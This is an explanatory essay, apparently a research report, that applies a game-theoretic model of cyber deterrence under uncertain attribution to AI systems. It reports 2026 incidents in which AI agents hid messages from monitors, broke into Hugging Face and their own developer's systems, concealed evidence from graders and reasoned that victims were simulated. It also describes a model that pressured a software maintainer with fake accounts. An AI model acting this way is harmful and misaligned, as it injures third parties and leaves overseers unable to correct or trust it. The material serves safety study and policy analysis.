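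Baliga and colleagues prove in general that if any attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. So an attacker's expected punishment, q · c · P in the inequality above, depends partly on what others do. In the example, the chance that A is traced and punished drops from 0.7 to zero because of something B did.

The process does not escalate indefinitely, because suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to each other. If the attack rates of A and B both rose from 0.2 to 0.4, a signal pointing to A would still give 70% confidence, so the suspects cannot all become harder to identify by attacking more. The model has only one equilibrium, unlike models of crime waves, in which overstretched police can leave a city stuck at either a low or a high level of crime.

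A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive opponent makes a mistake. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that if the US always retaliates first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

An attacker can also deliberately direct suspicion at someone else. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures. In an extension of the model, an attacker planning a false flag prefers to imitate a suspect that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. The defender is especially ready to believe evidence against a suspect whose attacks are easy to identify.

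### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Detecting more attacks can backfire if the defender cannot tell who made them. In one of the paper's examples, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is at least 75% confident of who attacked. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Iran misses a third of the attacks. When it detects one, it receives one of two signals. The first makes it 76% confident that Israel attacked, and the second occurs only if Saudi Arabia did, so Iran retaliates after either.

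Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss all look Saudi. A signal pointing to Saudi Arabia, which used to be conclusive, now leaves Iran only 38% confident of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence in a signal pointing to Israel falls to 62%, and it stops retaliating after that signal too. Israel and Saudi Arabia both end up attacking whenever they can.

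Better identification can also backfire. In another example, the US will retaliate against North Korea if it is at least 50% confident that North Korea attacked. An alarm goes off 75% of the time when North Korea attacks and 25% of the time when it doesn't. North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities, which is just often enough for an alarm to make the US 50% confident that North Korea attacked.

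The US now discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a third of the attacks that trigger an alarm. Finding the snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but an alarm without it becomes weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained it. At the old rate of attack, US confidence that North Korea is guilty falls to 40% after an alarm without the snippet. The US becomes more reluctant to retaliate after such an alarm, and North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

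*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a parallel, a game in which an AI assistant can prove to an attacker that the defender is strong. If the assistant stays silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender would be better off if the assistant had committed in advance to reveal nothing.

Baliga and colleagues identify four changes that never weaken deterrence:

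- Reducing false alarms makes every remaining signal more convincing. It also makes restraint more worthwhile, since a suspect that holds back is less likely to suffer retaliation anyway.
- Detecting more attacks helps if the defender identifies the culprit correctly in all the new cases.
- Detecting more attacks of every kind also helps if the defender remains equally good at identifying the culprits. The effect is the same as that of reducing false alarms.
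- Failing to detect an attack is better than detecting it and being too unsure to punish the attacker. The missed attack would have gone unpunished anyway, and it no longer confuses the evidence against other suspects.

### The cost of punishing the wrong party

A defender that retaliates at 60% confidence accepts that it may be wrong up to four times in ten. When it is wrong, the guilty party escapes and an innocent one has a grievance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay by the same three authors, describes a hypothetical case in which the US blames China for stealing plans for a fighter jet and disables Chinese military networks for a week. The thieves are actually Iranians working through a server in China. China responds with a cyberattack that causes deadly blackouts around Washington, and the US then fires missiles at a Chinese military computer facility.

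The formal model leaves out this kind of escalation because it treats the loss from a mistake as a fixed amount. The paper suggests that doubt might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading, since the victim of a mistaken reprisal may not know whom to hit back.

Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence directly. An attacker compares its risk of punishment if it attacks with its risk if it holds back. If those risks are 70% and 20%, attacking raises its risk by only 50 percentage points. If a suspect expects to be punished whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

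### Committing to a policy in advance

A defender that waits until after an attack to decide how to respond retaliates too little, because punishment can no longer prevent that attack. Baliga and colleagues show that if the defender can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, no attacker attacks more often than before, and some may attack less. A government might do this with a published doctrine and penalties for commanders who ignore it.

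A defender can deter attacks better by retaliating more often after strong signals of an attack and less often after uninformative ones. In one example with a single possible attacker, a middling signal appears a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. A stronger signal appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time otherwise. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. With the best commitment, it never retaliates after the middling signal and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the stronger one. Retaliating after the middling signal deters nothing, because the attacker runs the same risk if it holds back. The commitment raises the difference in retaliation risk between attacking and holding back from 1/6 to 1/4, which is enough to deter the attacker when its gain is small.

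Baliga put this informally in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018): "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off". A defender should aim the extra retaliation at the opponents that respond most to it and whose attacks are easiest to attribute. These may not be the most aggressive opponents.

In the model, adding a harsher punishment to the defender's options never increases attacks, but adding a milder one can, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit may choose it over the harsher punishment it would otherwise have used. A defender may therefore gain by ruling out mild responses in advance, although the model leaves out some dangers of harsh ones, such as making nuclear threats normal.

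Deterrence also requires attackers to believe that the defender can retaliate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) finds that a defender can sometimes deter an attack by signaling this ability, even if it cannot attribute attacks reliably. A group of defenders must also agree. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) considers a coalition that publicly fixes its voting rule before the adversary decides whether to attack. The choice of rule involves a trade-off between deterrence and the risk of unwarranted escalation.

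### Applying the model to AI systems

The 2020 paper contains no AI systems, so each application to them is an extrapolation.

Copies of one model create many suspects that are hard to tell apart. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea in 20 trials on simulated networks. All five versions relied on the same techniques in the early stages. They differed only when an attack got further, and then 55 to 80% of the techniques matched those on record for the real group. The experiment did not test whether human analysts would be fooled, and the agents never used custom malware or encrypted control channels, which real groups use.

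Suppose the evidence proves which model attacked, but ten equally suspect customers were running it. Each customer then has a 10% chance of being guilty, so a defender that needs 60% confidence punishes none of them. It could instead act against every copy of the model, but that would harm nine innocent customers along with the guilty one.

The model's vendor may be able to narrow the list of suspects. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive words or ideas in material that an agent will read, so that the vendor can search its records for them. In tests, this nearly always worked on agents that were not trying to evade it, and a version for hostile agents held up under attack. But the North Korean example suggests that if investigators expect a vendor's records to reveal its guilty customers, an attack that leaves no trace there looks like someone else's work. A system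 that could keep its actions out of the records would both remove evidence and appear innocent.

The two-suspect example applies most directly to developers with similar models. A developer known for losing control of its agents draws suspicion away from the others. After the incidents of 2026, investigators would have some reason to suspect OpenAI of the next unexplained intrusion by AI agents, and another company's system could exploit that suspicion. Distinctive identifiers might make the problem worse if attackers can copy them, because attackers would gain most from framing the developer whose systems are easiest to identify.

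A deliberate attack can also be mistaken for an accident. OpenAI describes the July intrusion as unintended. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of attacking a rival deliberately in a given year, and a 10% chance of causing an accident that leaves the same traces. An enforcer that sees those traces can be only 50% confident that the attack was deliberate. For its confidence to exceed 60%, the chance of an accident would have to fall below about 7%. Safety work that prevents accidents would therefore make deliberate attacks easier to punish. An enforcer could punish accidents too, but it would then be punishing systems that never chose to attack.

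Frequent small intrusions have a similar effect. If an enforcer sees 100 of them a year and one is the opening stage of a first strike, each has a 1% chance of being that one. A 1% chance justifies easy precautions such as replacing passwords, but not retaliation. Baliga and colleagues leave open whether a defender should reserve retaliation for the largest attacks and tolerate constant small ones. That policy might suit ordinary espionage, but it is riskier against a first strike because the victim may be unable to respond by the time the attack is obviously large.

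### Assumptions that fit AI systems badly

The model assumes that the defender knows every suspect, and Dam counts it among the theories that make this assumption. With AI systems, the culprit may be an agent that nobody knew was running. Suppose the two-suspect example has a third attacker that the defender has never heard of. It attacks with probability 0.2, like A and B, and its attacks are equally likely to be mistaken for A's or B's. When the signal points to A, the probability that A is guilty is then only 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.06 + 0.10), or about 0.47. The defender still believes it is 0.70, so it retaliates and hits an innocent party more than half the time. The threat still deters A and B but has no effect on the unknown attacker.

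Every attacker in the model also loses something when it is punished. An AI system that did not care about punishment would attack whenever it stood to gain anything. It would endanger even a defender that had little to fear from it directly, because it would draw suspicion away from systems that do care about punishment.

Another assumption is that attackers act separately and one at a time, but copies of a model may make the same choice at the same moment or work together. There may sometimes be no culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which harm results from many actions that were each reasonable, so investigators can hold only the whole group of agents responsible. A defender that wants to punish only the guilty then has no target, however good its evidence is.

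The model also omits fear between the attackers, which is central to dark-forest reasoning. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, distrust one another. If B becomes more aggressive, A has a stronger motive to strike B first. A can also strike C more safely, because others will suspect B. Fear and doubt about the culprit would then reinforce each other, so the model probably understates how far one AI system's aggression could spread.

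Finally, the defender in the model always gains something by punishing a culprit it is sure of. A developer is less certain to gain from punishing its own product.

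## What can developers do to a system that attacks, and would they do it?

A developer can usually stop its own AI system within hours. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after learning that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. It had passed up an earlier chance on June 27, when staff traced suspicious activity on its network to the same test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

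### A developer's powers over its model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond to an attack in several ways:

- It can stop a run, which ends the activity of particular agents. The model stays the same, so new agents may behave in the same way.
- It can revoke access by canceling the agents' passwords and keys or cutting their network connections. The agents can keep working, but they can reach less.
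- It can retrain the model, which changes how later copies behave.
- It can lock away or delete the weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. Nobody can run a model without them. Locking is reversible, while deletion is permanent if no other copy exists.
- It can abandon the model line, ending work on the model and on others derived from it, which may have inherited the behavior.

Besides any deterrent effect, stopping a run, revoking access and locking away weights incapacitate the system, which works even if it fears nothing.

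Incapacitating a system after an attack only limits how many more attacks it carries out. If each attack has a 50% chance of leading to a permanent shutdown, the system will carry out two attacks on average, or ten if the chance is 10%. A decisive strike takes only one attack, so to prevent it the developer would have to react to smaller offenses that came before.

### Training the behavior away

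Developers can retrain a system that attacks, using selection to remove whatever produced the attack. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This happens whether or not the model predicts the score or is motivated by it.

Suppose that cheating on a task earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses 1 point if the grader catches it. If the task is impossible, honest effort earns nothing, so training favors cheating unless the grader catches it more than half the time. If the model can instead earn half a point by reporting that the task is impossible, training favors the honest report once the grader catches more than a quarter of the cheating. The arithmetic resembles that of deterrence, but the penalty changes the model whether or not the model expects it.

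OpenAI's training had been rewarding the wrong behavior. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Impossible tasks probably made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is expanding training that rewards models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

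Retraining also depends on correctly diagnosing why the agents attacked. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their solutions as legitimate. The more obvious explanation was that they wanted the test answers, but they could already produce those. Training that penalized only looking up answers would therefore have left their main motive in place. The agents had also misjudged the scorer, since OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the answers.

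Messages from other agents also influenced what agents did. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

Graders can only penalize what they detect. If they miss attacks in some settings, training may produce a model that behaves well only in the other settings.

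### OpenAI's decisions before and after the intrusion

The table follows OpenAI's technical report. Artifactory is the software library through which its research agents could download programs.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI had found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Does not stop the wider activity |
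| June 27 | Responders link a scan of the internal network to ExploitGym agents, who are using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| July 5 | Agents have administrator control of Artifactory | Takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and begins rebuilding it |
| July 7 | | Resumes cybersecurity tests |
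| July 20 | Its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face intrusion | Blocks ExploitGym from running and cuts off the agents' access to Artifactory |
| July 23 | | Has shut down the main model's family and locked away its weights |
| July 25 | | Stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | One saved version of the family is still available | Shuts it down |

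Stopping the test on June 27 would have caused OpenAI little more than a delay. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, though responders apparently didn't learn this until July 5. A different team from the one that had seen the warning signs in May handled the July response, and its leaders did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

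On July 5 OpenAI revoked access but did not change the model. The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6, and agents used it to reach the internet again within two days. They also set up a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board existed, so deleting the board may not have removed what they had learned from it.

The response on July 20 went much further. Within hours, staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. What agents leave behind can be dangerous even after they have stopped. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model had found a signing key and forgery code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access, which locking away the first model's weights would not have prevented.

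OpenAI's monitoring system now pages researchers and security staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the June 27 alert had been classed as serious, this rule would probably have stopped the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But that estimate is based on an attack OpenAI had already studied, and an unfamiliar one might be harder to detect.

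Developers can also reduce the risk of attacks with safeguards they already use. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT customers, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The agents in July had run without these safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full hacking ability.

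### What it costs a developer to act

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

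According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had separately found that Astra, then unreleased, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety policy, which called for a pause. The pause is therefore only partial evidence of how a developer responds to an attack by its own system.

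OpenAI gave up less commercially than the lockdown might suggest. It had never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A different model regained administrator access on July 19, and OpenAI later released Astra, which belongs to the same family. OpenAI points out that these two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. That is a good reason to keep the model family if the training worked, but OpenAI judged this itself and had a commercial interest in the answer.

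Competition makes it harder for developers to act. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its safeguards made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

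But employees can push a developer to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

### The late disclosure of the DSEWiki episode

A developer can stop an attack without telling anyone. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources and full details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Members of Congress and state authorities also began asking questions.

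Suppose a developer loses K when an incident becomes public, and a further E if it is found to have hidden the incident. Disclosure then has a lower expected loss than hiding only if the chance of outsiders discovering the incident is above K / (K + E). If K and E are both 10, that chance must exceed 50%. If legal liability raises K to 30 and E stays at 10, the chance must exceed 75%.

Liability gives a developer more reason to prevent attacks, but also more reason to hide those that happen, unless the penalty for hiding them rises too.

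There is no evidence that OpenAI made such a calculation about its agents on DSEWiki, the German programming site. But if its employees shut the agents down on June 22, as the outside researchers inferred, the company knew about the episode more than two months before the public did. It would also have known before the Hugging Face attack that its agents were coordinating through other people's websites. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

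When Reuters broke the story on September 4, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but in Nolan's account the denial does not cover other executives.

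OpenAI gave its reasons a day later in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. It said it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident because it affected other companies' security, and had disclosed it the day after making the connection. It said it had considered the wiki episode an example of misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend) "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier research publications. It added that neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases.

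The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction because the agents on the wiki caused no obvious security breach. It is less clear if the agents tried to tamper with the site itself, as the researchers reported. One expert Reuters consulted called this a hacking attempt.

US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. A lack of standards does not explain that refusal either. OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when.

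On September 16 OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure framework and six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can now flag a case for review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and an attack on a rival would probably be one. Employees whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company.

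### When the attack helps the developer

The Hugging Face attack did not benefit OpenAI, which made it easier for the company to act against its own model. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Meta's case arose from a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which US Representative Ted Lieu's office posted. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if its system had crippled a competitor.

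Such a developer would have a reason to protect the system. In the earlier example with r = 0.3, a strike lets the system avoid an expected loss of 27, and punishment is a loss of 100. Suppose the developer is the only possible enforcer, and its gain from the attack lowers the chance of punishment from 50% to 20%. The expected loss from punishment is then at most 20, even if attribution is certain. This is less than 27, so the system gains by striking.

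The developer could allow an attack without ordering it, by monitoring less closely or deciding that an alert did not justify stopping a run. OpenAI's decision on June 27 seems to have been an honest mistake, but a developer that hoped to benefit from an attack could make the same decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. A developer could also keep a training method that produced such attacks because the resulting models performed well.

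Even a ruthless developer has some reason to remove a system that chooses its own targets, because the developer may be the next target. From July 9, OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI itself. They replaced a trusted file in its software library with one they controlled, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A developer that could reliably direct its system at competitors would have less to fear, but the developer would then be the attacker, using the system as a weapon.

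### Models that nobody can recall

All of these powers weaken once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, and the developer can't lock away their copies or cancel their access. It can release a retrained version, but users can keep the old one or train the new one to behave differently. Even when searching its own computers for every copy, OpenAI missed one saved version for six days.

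Other people can still disable individual copies. A cloud company can shut down the machines an attacker rents, and whoever runs a copy can switch it off. But if 1,000 people run a dangerous model and enforcers stop 99% of them, ten people are still running it. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private.

The developer has the most control before release, when it can still test the model, retrain it or decide not to publish it. It can use incidents discovered later to improve only the next model. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking ability its agents showed in July.

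## Does the prospect of punishment restrain AI systems?

Locking away a model's weights stops the model whatever its goals are. Deterrence has to work through the system's own choices, so it needs a system that meets four conditions:

1. It foresees the penalty.
2. It minds the penalty, meaning that avoiding it carries weight in the system's choices. The system need not feel anything.
3. It connects the penalty with the act, and recognizes what it is about to do as the kind of act that brings the penalty.
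4. It expects to escape the penalty if it holds back.

The inequality s · r · L > q · c · P assumes all of this. Experiments and incidents from 2026 suggest that AI agents often foresee penalties, at least those that affect their own tasks. But many agents responded by trying to hide what they had done, and one model attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

### What an AI system can lose

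A system that strikes out of fear must value something its rival could take. If it values its own continued operation, an enforcer can threaten the same loss by shutting it down. In the earlier example with r = 0.3 and q = 0.6, a strike avoided an expected loss of 27 but brought an expected punishment of 30, so the system would not strike. A system that cared half as much about its survival would compare 13.5 with 15 and still not strike, because caring less about survival weakens the motive to strike as much as it weakens the punishment. Deterrence is weaker when a rival can destroy something that an enforcer cannot or will not take away.

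Running a system as several copies creates this kind of gap. Suppose a system has ten copies and values each running copy at 10. A rival's strike would destroy all ten, a loss of 100, while an enforcer would shut down only the copy that attacked, a loss of 10. Even if punishment were certain, that loss would be smaller than the 27 the system saves by striking.

Locking away the weights of the whole model, as OpenAI did in July, brings the loss back up to 100. But this punishes each copy for what the others do. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of attacking, and any attack gets them all shut down, a copy that doesn't attack still faces a 63% chance of shutdown, so attacking raises its risk by only 37 percentage points. The threat works better on copies that reason alike and know it, because each can assume that the others will make the same choice.

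An agent that exists for a single task may stop running before any penalty arrives. METR and Redwood Research identified 11 agents as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. All 11 had stopped running by early on July 12, more than a week before OpenAI locked away the main model's weights. That response could have deterred the coordinators only if they had foreseen it and cared what happened to later copies. A new copy also starts without memories of earlier runs, so it can know about past punishments only from its training or from something it reads.

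Another system might care mainly about its score. It would have little reason to fear being destroyed by a rival, though it might attack anything that kept it from getting a high score. Courts and governments would have almost no direct way to deter it, because a fine or shutdown after grading would not change its score. They would have to pressure the developer, which can build a penalty into the grading.

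### Would legal rights make AI systems easier to deter?

An AI system today owns nothing a court could take. Its developer may also shut it down or retrain it even if it has harmed nobody, so refraining from harm does not guarantee its safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that existing law makes violent conflict more likely between people and advanced AI, by which they mean human-level systems that pursue long-term goals people do not share.

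Their argument starts from a game in which people and an AI system each either attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the system down or forcibly retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **People hold back** | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

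Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace. This prisoner's dilemma is harsher than the Hobbesian trap, in which a side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument on the discussion site LessWrong, gives two reasons: people might break the promise once it became burdensome to keep, and a slight shift in the balance of power could bring the conflict back.

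Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm under tort law, as corporations already can. Contracts would let people and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, each benefiting both sides.

Suppose trade is worth an extra 100 a month to each side and an attack ends it. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so peace is worth more once each side expects to trade for more than 20 months. Attacking is still the better response to an attack, since it yields 1,000 instead of nothing, so two sides already convinced that the other will attack would still fight.

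Their game is between people and an AI system, but the same rights could discourage one AI system from striking another. If two systems traded with each other, either would lose a trading partner by attacking. A system that survived an attack could sue instead of hitting back. Courts could also fine an attacker that owned property. A fine might deter even a system that expected its developer to replace it within a month, if it wanted the money for something that would continue after it was replaced.

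There are several objections:

- **Trade restrains an AI system only while it needs its partners.** Salib and Goldstein's game assumes a system that people still have some chance of defeating. A stronger system that could do its partners' work itself would give up little by attacking them.
- **Property can pay for an attack.** A system with money could rent computing power or hire people, which might bring a decisive strike within reach. The same wealth that gives the system something to lose would then reduce the chance that anyone could take it away.
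- **Rights could slow down the enforcers.** If tort claims covered shutdown and retraining, a developer might face a lawsuit for using its fastest ways of stopping an attack.
- **A legislature that grants rights can repeal them.** This is the same weakness that Salib and Goldstein see in a right not to suffer harm. It matters less for contracts because each completed trade has already benefited both sides, but an AI system that expected to lose its property would again have little reason to hold back.

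The comparison with corporations also has limits. Salib and Goldstein argue in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that contract and property rights would reduce the danger from AI for the same reason that they reduce danger within economies and between countries. But a corporation acts through managers, who can lose their own jobs, savings or freedom, and an AI system that owned property would have no such people making its decisions.

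The proposal also works only if the AI system has lasting goals that money can advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on one test, so the threat of losing a bank account would have done little to deter them.

### The penalty that agents expected in July

In ExploitGym, the test those agents were taking, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. The instructions explicitly warned that it would fail if it used any other route. After reading the research paper that describes the test, agents also expected an automated scorer to check their records and penalize cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such penalty.

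About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face anyway, according to METR and Redwood. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorized access only to the target server. Another explained why it was going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

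Expecting the scorer to disqualify them, many agents looked for ways to hide the evidence instead of stopping.

Hiding can undo deterrence even when a system takes the penalty seriously. If an attacker can cut the chance of attribution from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected punishment in the earlier example falls from 30 to 15, and a strike that avoids a loss of 27 becomes worthwhile again. Doubling the punishment would bring its expected value back to 30. It would also double what the attacker gains by hiding, so enforcers that raise penalties should expect attackers to try harder to avoid attribution.

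Some agents had already cheated and seen a correct answer. They believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next, so they had nothing left to lose. Other agents pressed them to volunteer for experiments that could end the volunteers' tasks but would tell the group more about the test. The recruiting agents also looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated over such a request, then reasoned that its prospects were "already near zero" and agreed.

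The threat had the opposite of its intended effect on these agents, because once a penalty seems certain, further offenses don't add to it. Their behavior also shows how little some agents valued their own continued operation compared with the group's success. METR and Redwood asked an AI model to identify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It found an interest in helping other agents or the group in 21 of them and an interest in the scorer in 97.

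The risk of failing held back at least one agent. It had prepared a test of the scorer but canceled it minutes before submitting its answer, after estimating that the test had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task. Deterrence relies on this kind of calculation, though the agent was protecting its score and gave no weight to harm to others.

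The agents hardly considered punishment by people. METR and Redwood found that agents often considered how to get past automated security checks, but rarely how to avoid being noticed by people. Training may explain the difference, since it repeatedly exposes agents to automated scorers, but seldom if ever to a lawsuit or a shutdown.

These findings do not show how many agents the threat of failure deterred. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR and Redwood analyzed only roughly 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the message board. The sample therefore leaves out most agents that never looked for a way to cheat. METR and Redwood also used AI models to sort the transcripts and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

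### Replays of the Mythos 5 attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month and later ran controlled experiments on it. AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

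In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case from the point where the model was about to submit the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk.

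After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 samples.

The instruction had a much larger effect than the evidence of harm, and it carried no stated penalty. Mythos 5 may have inferred that disobeying would mean failing the task, so fear of failure is not ruled out. Still, the result suggests that a clear rule at the right moment can prevent most attacks without a threat of shutdown or retraining.

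Mythos 5 often justified its attacks on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it inferred that an AI agent must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the clearly invalid arguments always favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They consider this evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

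A system that reasons this way may know that attacking real people brings punishment, and may want to avoid being punished, but the threat has no effect if the system concludes that no real people are involved. An AI system with reason to strike a rival might similarly conclude that the rival was a test environment, or that its own attack was defensive.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a legitimate hacking task and an opportunity to attack an uninvolved third party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

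| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
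| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Fear of a penalty is not among the main reasons for any model. But Järviniemi and colleagues did not vary the penalty, so they did not test whether a threat would have reduced the attacks. They also caution that some of the reasoning was hard to interpret, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behavior.

The reasons a model refrains from attacking matter as well as how often it refrains. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Such obstacles can protect a victim even from a system that no punishment would deter, but a more capable model with the same dispositions might overcome them.

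### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

No one threatened the agents in either incident while they were deciding what to do. Wargames are a closer test of whether threats restrain models, because each player can threaten the other. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. A larger study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers.

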